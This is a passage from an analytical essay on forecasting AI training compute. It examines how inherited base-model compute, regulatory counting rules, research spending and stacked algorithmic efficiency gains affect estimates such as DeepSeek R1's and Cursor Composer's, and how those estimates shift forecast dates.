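Better algorithms also take much longer to make such a base obsolete. Suppose a developer has 1e25 FLOP to spend and can either continue from the base with the original algorithms or start again with current ones. Starting again is better only once algorithms have become more than 11 times as efficient. If further training from the old weights gets 90% of the current efficiency multiplier, the threshold rises to 100. Algorithms would reach those thresholds in about one and two years if efficiency grew tenfold a year, and in roughly two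 and four years if it grew 3.5-fold a year. This comparison treats a FLOP of RL as interchangeable with a FLOP of pretraining, which is only a rough approximation.

Barnett suggested that if reuse were very valuable, it might become harder to train leading models without access to earlier ones. He expected this effect to be small for a series of growing runs, but it is considerable when a small training stage builds on a large base model.

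The multiple can also change quickly. If the developer goes back to the base and runs a new RL stage of 1e26 FLOP, new compute grows tenfold, but lineage compute grows only 1.8-fold, from 1.1e26 to 2e26, so the multiple falls from 11 to 2. With an RL stage of 1e27 FLOP, it would be 1.1, and Barnett's conclusion would hold again. While later stages are catching up with the base, a forecaster who tracks only new compute will therefore see much faster growth than one who tracks the whole lineage.

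## What published compute figures include and what recent models inherited

Forecasters fit the supply side of their models to published compute figures for past training runs, so the rules for compiling those figures determine whether a supply trend describes new compute or lineage compute. The fivefold annual growth cited in the previous section comes from Epoch AI, which keeps a public database of more than 3,700 models.

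### What Epoch AI's database counts

Epoch AI's written rules include lineage compute in a model's training compute. *Estimation*, Epoch AI's guide to how its staff fill in the database, defines training compute as the total for all stages, including any pretrained base model the developer used as a component. A separate column holds the compute for fine-tuning alone. The running example would have 1.1e26 FLOP in the training compute column and 1e25 FLOP in the fine-tuning column.

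According to Epoch AI's *Records*, only 260 of the 3,731 models have an entry for fine-tuning compute, and 709 have one for the base model. A researcher can therefore split total training compute into inherited and new compute for at most 37% of the models with a known base. Only 1,429 models have a figure for total training compute.

Unlike its compute figures, Epoch AI's training times leave out the training of a base model that had already been published. If the base in the example were a published model, dividing the final model's training compute by its training time would divide the FLOP of both stages by the hours of the RL run alone, and so overestimate the speed of that run 11-fold.

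A figure may also leave out some stages even when the rule is to count them all. Epoch AI illustrates its columns with Llama 2 70B, and the calculation for that entry uses only pretraining. This is correct for the base model, but anyone who used the figure for the chat model that Meta built from it would omit the fine-tuning stage.

Compute estimates can also undercount RL. When Epoch AI counts operations, it uses the usual 6 per parameter per token, but RL with a reference copy of the model takes about 10, so the same calculation would miss 40% of the RL stage's compute. The undercount can be far larger if the model searches before it acts. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, gives figures for AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4e13 FLOP and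 training on that move took about 1e11, so counting only the training would miss more than 99% of the compute.

When a developer discloses too little about a model for a direct estimate, Epoch AI sometimes estimates its training compute from its test scores. It fits curves of score against training compute using models whose compute is known, then finds the compute at which those curves reach the undisclosed model's scores. The result is closer to a from-scratch equivalent than to lineage compute, because it estimates how much compute a typical model in the comparison group would have needed to reach the same scores. In the version of the running example where RL helps as much as a fivefold larger pretraining run, this method would give about 5e26 FLOP instead of 1.1e26.

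Epoch AI advises researchers to exclude these estimates from studies of how scores depend on compute, since the estimates are themselves inferred from scores and the reasoning would be circular. I would be just as wary of using them in a trend in compute supply, because some of the apparent increase in compute reflects better training.

 

Epoch AI gives each entry a confidence label. The 90% interval is a factor of 3 either way for "Confident" entries, 10 for "Likely" and about 31 for "Speculative". Adding the example's RL stage to its base raises the total by 10%, which is too small to detect at any of these levels. Leaving out the base would lower the total by a factor of 11, which should be detectable for a well-documented model.

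### Counting rules written for regulators

Several laws impose duties on developers whose models exceed a compute threshold, so regulators have had to decide which compute counts toward it. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 1e25 FLOP is among the most capable, and requires its developer to assess and reduce the risks it poses to society. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how developers should add up a model's "cumulative" compute.

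The European Commission requires a developer that starts from existing weights, or merges them into its model, to count the compute used to train those weights. The developer must also count the compute used to generate any synthetic training data that isn't public. If it generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, all 100 count. Developers can leave out evaluations, exploratory research, failed experiments, and the training of teacher models used for distillation and of reward models, which score a model's attempts during RL.

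For models outside this high-risk class, the guidelines count only the compute that directly updates the weights, so a model can have two correct figures under the same guidelines.

Another rule, for companies that modify somebody else's model, compares new compute with inherited compute. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, such a company takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. The RL stage in the running example uses a tenth of the base model's compute, so it would fall well below that threshold.

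Erben and colleagues also count all computation that directly updates the final model's weights, but they treat some kinds of reuse differently. If a developer combines ten models of 1e25 FLOP each into a mixture of experts, they would count only the largest model, recording 1e25 FLOP instead of 1e26. They reason that combining models doesn't necessarily create new abilities, though they acknowledge that developers could hide compute this way. For merged models that share a base, they count the base once and add the compute that specialised each model. They would also let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the total. The RL stage in the example is 9% of the lineage's compute, so under that rule developers might never report it separately.

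Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, propose a much broader count. They include all the compute a developer uses in producing the finished system, including discarded experiments and the training of teacher models, because developers could otherwise shift work into uncounted categories. But they exempt existing open models, because records of how those models were made are often incomplete and anyone can use the models anyway.

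That exemption creates a new loophole, because a developer could release its base model openly and then leave it out of the count. Casper and colleagues suggest closing it by counting anything the developer itself released in, for example, the six months before the new project began. In the running example, the same weights could count as 1e25 FLOP plus research if the base were another company's open model, or at least 1.1e26 FLOP if it were the developer's own.

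| Rule | Inherited base model | Failed experiments | Training of a teacher model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Counts | Don't count | Doesn't count |
| Erben and colleagues | Counts, but only the largest if there are several | Don't count | Doesn't count |
| Casper and colleagues | Counts unless it was already open | Count | Counts |

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of large AI developers, has published a brief on the same question. According to Casper and colleagues, the brief excludes open resources and the training of teacher models. They report that the European Commission's draft guidelines included the training of teacher models, but the final version does not. California's SB 53, a 2025 law with a threshold of 1e26 operations, includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, RL or other material changes that the developer makes to an earlier model.

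These rules are designed for regulation, not forecasting. A regulator needs a figure that developers can estimate before training and can't easily manipulate. Small errors hardly matter for a threshold, and the European Commission accepts errors of up to 30%. A forecaster needs a counting method that stays the same from year to year and reflects what developers can build. The exemption for open models is especially unhelpful for forecasting, because open base models are the source of inherited compute that the most developers can use. If more figures come from legal filings in future, a change in the rules could also be mistaken for a change in compute growth.

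### What recent models inherited

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has disclosed more than most. Its reasoning model R1 starts from the base model of DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported about 2.8 million GPU-hours and $5.6 million for V3. The version of its R1 paper that *Nature* published in September 2025 reports 147,000 GPU-hours and $294,000 for the additional work on R1, about 5% of the cost of V3.

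Even this overstates the new compute in R1's lineage. About 101,000 of those GPU-hours went into R1-Zero, a separate RL model that helped produce training data for R1 but whose weights R1 didn't inherit. R1's own training took about 41,000 GPU-hours, or 1.5% of V3's total.

Outside estimates had been much higher. Erben and colleagues, citing one of them, put post-training at about 20% of R1's compute. That estimate is in FLOP and DeepSeek's disclosure is in GPU-hours, but converting the hours to FLOP would probably widen the gap, because chips spend much of their time waiting during RL and so perform fewer FLOP per hour than in pretraining. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5% to 20% in RL, and their appendix gives a lower RL range of 1% to 10%. If estimates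 for such a well-documented model can be off by a factor of four or more, estimates for closed models should have very wide error bars.

The two DeepSeek models also depend on each other. Casper and colleagues object that the widely quoted $6 million for V3 leaves out R1, although the finished V3 learned partly from R1's outputs. They are right that a full account of the project should include both, but based on the costs DeepSeek later reported, adding R1 raises the total by only about 5%. DeepSeek said its figure excluded the research and experiments before V3's final run, and these probably cost much more than R1 did.

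For other open models, the later stages can use far less compute than pretraining. Erben and colleagues estimate that fine-tuning Llama 3 405B on examples took about 3.5e23 FLOP, around 1% of the 3.8e25 used for pretraining. The Allen Institute for AI built Tülu 405B on Llama 3 405B and trained it further on pairs of better and worse answers. This stage took an estimated 5e20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the pretraining compute, but still raised the model's average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

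Cursor's coding models are at the opposite extreme. eWeek reported Lee Robinson's figure that Composer 2 inherited only about a quarter of its compute. The new compute was therefore about three times the inherited compute, or about nine times the European Commission's threshold of one third for modified models. For Composer 2.5, which starts from the same checkpoint, Cursor said that 85% of the compute went into additional training and RL, according to The Decoder's *Cursor's Composer 2.5 matches Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 benchmarks*.

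If the base is counted the same way in both percentages, we can use them to calculate how fast Cursor's training compute grew. With the base as 1 unit, Composer 2 has a lineage compute of 4 units, including 3 new ones, and Composer 2.5 has about 6.7, including 5.7 new ones. New compute therefore grew by 89% and lineage compute by 67%. The two rates are fairly close because the base was already only a quarter of Composer 2's lineage compute.

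Moonshot AI built Kimi K2.5, which has 32 billion active parameters, on its earlier model Kimi K2. It reports 15.5 trillion tokens of pretraining for K2 and about 15 trillion more for K2.5. By the 6 × N × T rule, the combined pretraining took roughly 5.9e24 FLOP, which would put Composer 2 at about 2.3e25 and Composer 2.5 at about 3.9e25. If Robinson counted only the additional K2.5 pretraining, all three figures would be about half as large.

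This also narrows down what Cursor could mean by "10x more total compute" for its next model. If Composer 2.5 is the baseline, using its lineage compute instead of its new compute raises the estimate for the next model by only 18%, compared with the 11-fold difference in the running example.

Composer 2 is difficult to classify under the exemption for open models. Moonshot said in a statement, reproduced by Willison (2026), that Cursor accessed Kimi K2.5 through a hosting company, Fireworks AI, as part of a commercial partnership. Casper and colleagues exempt open resources that a developer gets for free but count purchases and partnerships. Because the weights were open but Cursor's access was commercial, a count of either 3 or 4 units is defensible, before adding any research.

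| Model and later stage | New compute as a share of the total | Total divided by new compute | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 405B, fine-tuning on examples | About 1% | About 110 | Outside estimate |
| DeepSeek-R1, all later work including R1-Zero | About 5% | About 20 | Reported GPU-hours |
| DeepSeek-R1, post-training | About 20% | About 5 | Outside estimate |
| Composer 2, continued pretraining and RL | About 75% | 1.3 | Company statement |
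| Composer 2.5, additional training and RL | About 85% | 1.2 | Company statement |

The range is too wide for a single correction factor to work for all recent models. The table also doesn't show a trend, because Cursor specialised another company's model for coding, whereas Meta trained its own general-purpose model.

There is much less evidence for closed models. Epoch AI argued in September 2025 that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released earlier that year, because OpenAI had concentrated on post-training a smaller model. OpenAI has published neither total, so this is an estimate. If it is right, total training compute fell from one major release to the next while post-training grew, and a forecaster who inferred one trend from the other would get its direction wrong.

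No public source appears to break down the compute of closed models from 2026, such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, into an inherited base, continued pretraining and RL. The developers haven't said how much compute these models inherited, and the figures for Composer and DeepSeek are a poor substitute. There is some reason to think that models often share a base. Denain and Wu suggest that the unreleased models OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai sell to particular customers may be lightly retrained versions of their public ones, but this is an assumption in their analysis, and the companies haven't disclosed it.

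### The research behind the final run

All of these figures leave out most of what developers spend on research computing. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which roughly $500 million went into the final training runs of released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

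Denain and Wu checked whether this was unusual. Two Chinese AI companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026. Denain and Wu converted the estimated FLOP of each company's released models into dollars, using ranges for chip utilisation and for the price of a GPU-hour ($1.50 to $3.00). They compared the result with the company's spending in a period starting and ending one quarter earlier, because developers pay for a model's research before they release it.

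| Company | Spending period | Research compute spending | Share for final runs | Total divided by final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | 10.4 |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | 4.4 |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | 8.1 |

Final training runs account for a minority of compute spending at every company, but the exact shares are uncertain. About 40% of MiniMax's estimated training compute comes from one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share would be about 12%, but this is a lower bound because the total still includes research spending on those models. Z.ai's disclosed spending covers only computing services from other companies, so its true share may be lower than 12.3%.

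This spending counts toward programme compute. If the developer in the running example had OpenAI's ratio, and a dollar bought the same number of FLOP in research as in final runs, its programme compute would be about 1.1e27 FLOP. The real figure would probably be lower, because chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run.

The lineage compute would still be 1.1e26 FLOP, because an experiment counts toward it only if the developer continues training from that experiment's checkpoint. Programme compute is also hard to assign to a single model. The same experiments can inform several releases, so adding their full compute to each release's total would count it more than once.

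Annual spending on final runs also differs from the lineage compute of that year's models. If a company trained a base model in 2023 and added an RL stage in 2024, the base model's compute would count toward the new model's lineage but not toward the company's 2024 spending. To avoid double counting, Denain and Wu count a base model only once when a company releases both it and a fine-tuned version.

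The split between research and final runs matters most for developers who come later. If most of the spending goes to finding out what works, a competitor that learns this from published papers or from the leading models could match those models for a fraction of the original spending. Companies behind the frontier should then use a larger share of their compute for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this prediction, but Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's share, and Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question.

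## Whether efficiency gains multiply when they are stacked

Researchers estimate how much algorithms have improved by comparing the compute used to produce models of equal ability, so an error in published compute figures causes an error in the efficiency multiplier. Forecasters often multiply several such gains, such as those from pretraining, post-training and better use of a finished model. The most direct experiments suggest that multiplying overstates the total gain from pretraining improvements, but it could understate the total when a better base model makes RL work better.

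### How researchers measure a multiplier

Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, measure what they call the compute-equivalent gain in four steps:

1. Train a model with compute C without the new method, and record its score.
2. Train a model with the same compute and the new method, and record its higher score.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model without the method would need to reach the higher score.
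4. Divide C′ by C.

If a model trained with 1e24 FLOP scores 50% without the method and 60% with it, and reaching 60% without it would take 5e24 FLOP, the gain is 5x.

Davidson and colleagues took scores from other papers instead of running their own experiments. Often they could only estimate a lower bound on the gain, by finding a larger model without the improvement that the improved model still beat. For example, Toolformer, a model fine-tuned to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools, beat GPT-3 on maths and factual questions. GPT-3 had about 20 times as much training compute, so the gain was more than 20x. Fine-tuning Toolformer took only about 0.1% of its pretraining compute.

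The size of a gain depends heavily on the test. Fine-tuning on carefully cleaned scientific text was worth about 5x on science benchmarks and more than 67x on maths. Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* explains that the target score matters too. The gain looks small if older methods can reach the target with a bit more compute, and enormous if the target is almost out of their reach. Two multipliers from different tests may therefore not be comparable, even though both are in units of compute.

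### When multiplication works

Forecasters multiply efficiency gains because effective compute is itself a product of several factors. If better pretraining is worth 3x, post-training 5x and better tools at run time 2x, multiplying them gives 30x. AI companies also describe their progress as a list of multipliers. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that leading companies regularly find small multipliers of about 1.2x, sometimes 2x and occasionally 10x. Five gains of 1.2x and two of 2x would multiply to about 10x.

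Efficiency gains multiply exactly if researchers measure each one on top of the previous ones. Suppose method A cuts the compute needed for some score from 1e26 to 2.5e25 FLOP, and adding method B cuts it to 1.25e25. The total gain is 4 × 2 = 8x, however the methods interact. METR (2026) measured gains this way in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as fast as possible. Successive records made training 31 times faster. METR attributes 6.7x to ideas imported from elsewhere, 3.0x to adapted ideas and 1.6x to newly invented ones. These figures multiply to the total, apart from rounding, because each record built on the one before. They don't show how much an invented idea would have helped on its own, and they measure training time rather than FLOP.

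Suppose instead that researchers test A and B separately, and each cuts the original 1e26 FLOP to 2.5e25, a 4x gain. A forecaster who multiplies the two gains gets 16x, but using both methods together gives only 8x. For a run of 1e26 physical FLOP, the forecaster would record 1.6e27 effective FLOP instead of 8e26. This could happen if A removes duplicate text from the training data and B makes the training program skip text the model already predicts well. Both save compute that would have gone into repeated text, and a developer can save that compute only once. The error grows with the number of methods. If a third method gives 4x alone but only 2x on top of the others, the product is 64x and the true gain is 16x.

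A forecaster who multiplies separately measured gains has to assume that researchers measured them all against the same baseline, that each gain stays the same when the methods are combined, and that each gain holds at the scale of the forecast.

Some speed-ups also apply to only part of the work. FlashAttention, for example, triples the speed of attention, one of the steps in a language model's computation. If attention took 30% of the running time, this would make the whole model only 1.25 times as fast. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment, argues that such gains add up instead of multiplying.

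Run-time gains are easy to count twice. Reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, perform better partly because of their training and partly because they use more compute per question. By one estimate, their advantage is equivalent to ten times the pretraining compute. If a forecaster includes that 10x and then adds a separate bonus for longer thinking, as GATE's run-time formula would, some of the gain from longer thinking is counted twice.

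### Experiments that combine methods

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct test in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They trained small language models from scratch and measured how much compute each needed to reach a set loss. Starting from a modern Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, they replaced one component at a time with an older version to see how much efficiency the model lost. A newer way of encoding token order improved efficiency by 1.44x, and a newer activation function improved it by 1.17x.

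They then replaced four components at once to approximate an early Transformer from 2017. They also compared the modern model with an LSTM, the main type of language network before the Transformer.

| Comparison | Product of separate gains | Combined gain, from fitted curves | Combined gain, from individual runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early to modern Transformer | 3.55x | 1.33x | 2.7x |
| LSTM to modern Transformer | 21.7x | 7.9x | 5.9x |

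The product of the separate gains exceeded the combined gain in both comparisons, by a factor of 1.3 to 3.7. The range is wide because the combined gain depends on whether it is estimated from curves fitted across model sizes or from individual training runs. Gundlach and colleagues prefer the fitted curves. But the separate gains come from individual runs, so the last column is arguably the fairer comparison, and it shows a much smaller gap for the four Transformer components.

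Their suggested explanation is that an old component can work worse in a new design than in the old one. Swapping a single new component for its old version would then exaggerate how much the new one had contributed. If this is right, adding each new component to the old design instead could give quite different numbers. The experiments also cover only pretraining, in models with at most 29 million parameters, so they provide little evidence about combining pretraining with RL.

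Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, measured a combined gain of up to 3.5x in small models. According to Epoch AI, the combination was FlashAttention plus two changes to the network. Gundlach and colleagues note that FlashAttention saves time without reducing the number of FLOP. A forecaster who includes it in the efficiency multiplier has to check that the estimate of FLOP per dollar doesn't already count the same speedup.

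### Gains that grow with scale

A gain can also change with the size of the training run. Gundlach and colleagues fitted curves of the form

L − E = A × C^(−α)

to their results, where L is the loss, E is the loss that no amount of training would remove, C is training compute, and A and α are constants. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. Setting the two losses equal shows that the Transformer's advantage grows in proportion to C^(0.093/0.067 − 1), or about C^0.39, where C is the Transformer's compute. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore makes the advantage about 2.4 times larger. In the experiments, it rose from 7.9x at an easy loss target to 29x at a harder one.

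Extrapolated to 1.3e22 FLOP, their figure for typical notable models of 2023, the efficiency gain from switching from LSTMs to early Transformers is 352x. Chinchilla scaling, a better rule for dividing compute between model size and data, gives another 3.7x and also helps large runs more than small ones. All the other changes they included give only 2.6x combined, for a total of about 3,360x.

This extrapolation goes far beyond the experiments, which used around 1e17 FLOP. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total could range from 485x to 35,860x, even if the curves still matched the measured losses at 1e16 FLOP. The 3,360x figure is therefore only a rough guide, but the Transformer's growing advantage within the experiments is much better supported.

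Gains that look constant in small experiments may also grow with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume a 2x gain from mixture-of-experts models at every scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) cites two studies that estimate gains of 7x at 1e22 FLOP and 20x at 1e20 FLOP, and both found that the gain increases with compute. Other gains may shrink. Forethought also cites a paper claiming that filtering training data helps small runs but that very large runs do best without it.

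If efficiency gains grow with scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the baseline model used for comparison. In an example from Gundlach and colleagues, developers train the same kind of mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more and more compute. Its efficiency relative to an LSTM grows by 63% a year, because the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM increases with scale. The same models are always 2x as efficient as an ordinary Transformer, so the growth rate against that baseline is zero.

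Many timeline models express the compute requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, and developers already had Transformers in 2020. If much of a measured rate of efficiency improvement comes from the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, that rate is therefore too high for these models, unless later inventions have brought similar gains. The efficiency multiplier also depends on the growth of compute, so part of the expected efficiency gain will not occur if training runs stop growing.

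### Estimates of the yearly rate

Most estimates of the overall rate compare whole models, which avoids combining separate gains. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell about 3x a year between 2012 and 2023, for a total of 22,000x. The extrapolation by Gundlach and colleagues gives about 2.1x a year over the same period.

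Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, include post-training. They combined the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability number for each model, and related it to training compute with the equation

capability = k × log(compute) + b

Here k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. The estimate of k, which averaged 0.168, comes from the Llama, Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 families, because the models within each family share a training method and differ mainly in compute. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

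The range is 1x to 50x, mostly because k is so uncertain. Using Llama 2 alone gives an estimate of 4x a year, while using Llama 3.1 alone gives 20x. Ho and colleagues also assume that progress is equally fast at every scale, because they have too little data to test whether it is.

MIRI's estimate of catch-up progress uses a simpler method. For each score on a benchmark index, it tracks the smallest amount of compute that any model had used to reach that score between 2023 and 2025. The median rate across scores is 16x a year and a weighted average is 57x. The rates for individual scores range from 2x to about 30,000x, which led one commenter to call the method unreliable. Leaving out Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, which the commenter suspected of distorting the result, lowers the average to 44x but leaves the median at 16x. For reasoning models, MIRI used the published scores at the highest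 effort setting, so its rate already includes some of the benefit of extra run-time compute, and multiplying it by another run-time gain would count that benefit twice.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three estimates of algorithmic progress with halving times of six to eight months. One concerns training compute, another is Amodei's guess, and the third is based on the price of running models. A smaller model that matches an older one takes less compute to train and costs less to run, so multiplying the training and running figures would count some of the same progress twice.

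### When missing compute looks like progress

All of these estimates divide the compute used to train an older model by the compute used to train a newer, equally capable one. If the newer model's figure omits compute inherited from earlier training runs, the estimate overstates algorithmic progress.

Suppose the model in the running example matches a model that another developer trained from scratch two years earlier with 4.4e26 FLOP. Its lineage compute is 1.1e26, so algorithms and data became 4 times as efficient, or 2x a year. If the database lists only the RL stage of 1e25, the gain appears to be 44x, or 6.6x a year. In general,

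measured yearly rate = true yearly rate × x^(1/t)

where x is the lineage compute divided by the recorded compute (11 in this case) and t is the number of years between the models. Over five years, the same omission would raise a true rate of 2x to only 3.2x.

The formula assumes that the older model's compute figure is complete. If both models' figures are too low by the same factor, the error cancels and the rate is correct. The rate is too high if the missing share grows over time and too low if it shrinks. For example, if the developer's next model has an RL stage of 1e26 FLOP on the same base, x falls from 11 to 2. Comparing the two models by new compute alone would then understate the efficiency gain by a factor of 5.5.

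In the equation from Ho and colleagues, leaving out a factor x raises b by k × log(x). With their average k, leaving out the example's base would raise b by 0.40, equal to about 16 months of algorithmic progress at their measured rate. Leaving out the RL stage instead would raise b by the equivalent of about 20 days of progress.

MIRI's method is especially sensitive to such errors because it selects the model with the least compute, so it is likely to pick one with missing compute. An early version of its analysis gave about 200x a year because Epoch AI's database had incorrect compute estimates for a few models. MIRI corrected the estimates but doesn't say whether they were wrong because they left out a base model's compute.

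| Estimate | Yearly gain | Does the compute include an inherited base? |
|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | About 3x | Mostly not an issue, since it covers pretraining |
| Gundlach and colleagues | About 2.1x | Not an issue, since every model starts from scratch |
| Ho and colleagues | About 6x | Probably, but they don't appear to state a rule |
| MIRI | 16x to 57x | Generally yes, but most figures leave out post-training |

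Ho and colleagues say they want the compute of the "final training run", which could mean the latest stage or all stages. Several of them work at Epoch AI, whose database includes the base model's compute, so their figures probably do too. MIRI takes its figures from the same database. MIRI thinks post-training takes less than 10% of pretraining compute for most of its models, though much more for some, such as Grok 4. Leaving out the base model's compute wouldn't affect the older gains that Davidson and colleagues collected, because they compare models with and without a method and list fine-tuning compute separately. Such an omission is therefore unlikely to explain much of the difference between these estimates.

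Distillation may be a bigger problem. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. The student looks about 33 times as efficient if only its own compute is counted, but training both models took slightly more compute than training the teacher alone. Ho and colleagues leave out models they know to be distilled. MIRI keeps them, since a developer who is catching up can learn from a better model. A developer at the frontier can't, so MIRI's rate is probably too high for forecasts of the most advanced systems. But when Ho and colleagues added distilled models, their estimate fell slightly, to 5x a year, so known cases of distillation can't explain why MIRI's rate is so much higher. Undisclosed cases could still matter, since developers often don't say when they have used distillation.

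A forecaster can sometimes get the right effective compute from the wrong multiplier. In the example, multiplying the recorded 1e25 FLOP by 44 gives 4.4e26, the same as multiplying the lineage compute of 1.1e26 FLOP by 4. The errors cancel only if the multiplier and the compute come from the same records. A forecaster who takes 44x from one source and 1.1e26 FLOP from another gets 4.8e27, which is 11 times too high.

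### When gains reinforce each other

Measuring gains separately can also understate the total. Suppose better pretraining gives a 4x efficiency gain, and RL gives 2x on the old base model but 3x on the improved one. Multiplying the gains measured on the old base gives 8x, but the combined gain is 12x.

Some evidence supports this. In the chess experiments described earlier, models with more pretraining improved faster during RL. Those experiments varied the amount of pretraining rather than its algorithms, but if a better algorithm is equivalent to more compute, it should help RL in the same way. Davidson and colleagues also note that prompting for step-by-step reasoning usually helps larger models more, and that some other techniques only start to work once a model is large enough.

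Forethought makes a similar case for RL on problems with checkable answers, because small models stop improving at a much lower level than large ones. It thinks RL gains probably grow with scale but finds no conclusive evidence, partly because there is no agreed way to measure what RL adds outside its training tasks.

These results don't necessarily conflict with those of Gundlach and colleagues. Changes to the same training stage may remove the same inefficiencies, while a better base model gives RL more capability to build on. It seems plausible that gains overlap within a stage and reinforce each other between stages. However, no published experiment appears to have tested better methods for pretraining, post-training and run time in all combinations.

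Until someone tests how the gains combine, rates measured on whole models are the safer choice because they already include any overlap or reinforcement between gains. A forecaster who uses such a rate shouldn't multiply it by a separate post-training gain. Davidson and Houlden could reasonably add a post-training gain to their estimate of training efficiency because that estimate excluded post-training.

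## Whether the omission makes forecasts too early or too late

Leaving out inherited compute makes a forecast too late if the missing compute belongs to the supply of compute, and too early if it belongs to the compute required or if the forecaster mistakes it for algorithmic progress. The size of the error depends on how long supply takes to grow by the missing factor.

### Converting a factor into years

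Suppose supply is S today and grows by a factor of g each year. It reaches a requirement T after

t = ln(T/S) / ln(g)

years. If the forecaster records supply as m times too small, or the requirement as m times too large, the forecast date moves later by

delay = ln(m) / ln(g)

An error in the opposite direction moves the forecast earlier by the same amount. The growth rate g must include everything the forecaster counts towards supply, including better algorithms. The table gives the delay in years for a factor of 2, 5 or 11. All the shifts in this section are calculated from these formulas, except where a named source gives a date.

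| Yearly growth | What grows at about this rate | Factor of 2 | Factor of 5 | Factor of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.49x | Chip performance per dollar | 1.7 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| 2.5x | Computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| 4.2x | Training compute in Barnett's report | 0.5 | 1.1 | 1.7 |
| 10.7x | Effective compute, according to Astral Codex Ten | 0.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 50x | Effective compute, from Epoch AI's 2026 estimates | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

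The 2.5x figure comes from Epoch AI, which puts the growth of quarterly chip sales in 2023 at roughly 6x.

In Barnett's chain of summed past runs, the factor m depends on the growth rate. At 4.2-fold annual growth, the chain totals 1.31 times the compute of the latest run, so leaving out the earlier runs delays the forecast by about 0.2 years, or ten weeks. At 1.3-fold growth, the chain totals 4.3 times the latest run, and the delay is 5.6 years. Slower growth lengthens the delay because the earlier runs are larger relative to the latest one and because supply takes longer to grow by any given factor.

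### Missing compute on the supply side

A forecaster might set the requirement at the compute for one complete training run but track only the compute developers put into their latest training stage. If the requirement is 1e28 FLOP and the latest stage is the running example's RL stage of 1e25 FLOP, new compute growing 4.2-fold a year reaches the requirement in 4.8 years. If the base keeps its full value, lineage compute already totals 1.1e26 FLOP and, growing at the same rate, reaches the requirement in 3.1 years, so the forecast is 1.7 years too late.

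The delay is shorter if the base loses value when it is reused. At a reuse efficiency of 70%, the missing factor is 8 and the delay is 1.4 years, while at 10% the factor is 2 and the delay is about six months.

The 1.7-year figure also depends on developers continuing to enlarge the base, so that lineage compute is still 11 times new compute on the forecast date. If instead the base stays at 1e26 and only the RL stage grows 4.2-fold a year, the base will be 1% of the total by the time new compute approaches 1e28. Counting it would then bring the date forward by about three days. The m in the formula is therefore the ratio of lineage compute to new compute on the forecast date, which may be very different from today's ratio.

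Forecasters who take their compute supply trend from Epoch AI's database mostly avoid omitting inherited compute, since the database's rules count the base model's training compute. The omission is more likely in a forecast based on what a company says it spent on RL, or on legal filings that exempt open models.

### A requirement read off a cheap later stage

The opposite mistake is to look at a finished model, see that a small training stage produced a valuable ability, and take that stage's compute as the total the ability requires.

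DeepSeek's figures for R1 make it easy to leave out the base model, because training R1 from V3 cost only about 5% as much as training V3 itself. A developer who couldn't download V3's weights would have to train the base too, which would bring the total to about 20 times the cost of the R1 training alone. If a forecaster compared only the cost of the R1 training with the budgets of developers who had no base, the forecast date would be 2.1 years too early, assuming budgets grow 4.2-fold a year.

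For a system nobody has built yet, a forecaster can't simply check whether the necessary base exists. Suppose the system needs an RL stage of 1e27 FLOP, a hundred times the RL compute in the example. If the existing 1e26 FLOP base is good enough, 1e27 FLOP is the right requirement for the developer that owns it. If RL on that scale is worthwhile only with a base trained on ten times as much compute as the RL stage, the developer needs 1.1e28 FLOP in total, and the forecast is again 1.7 years too early.

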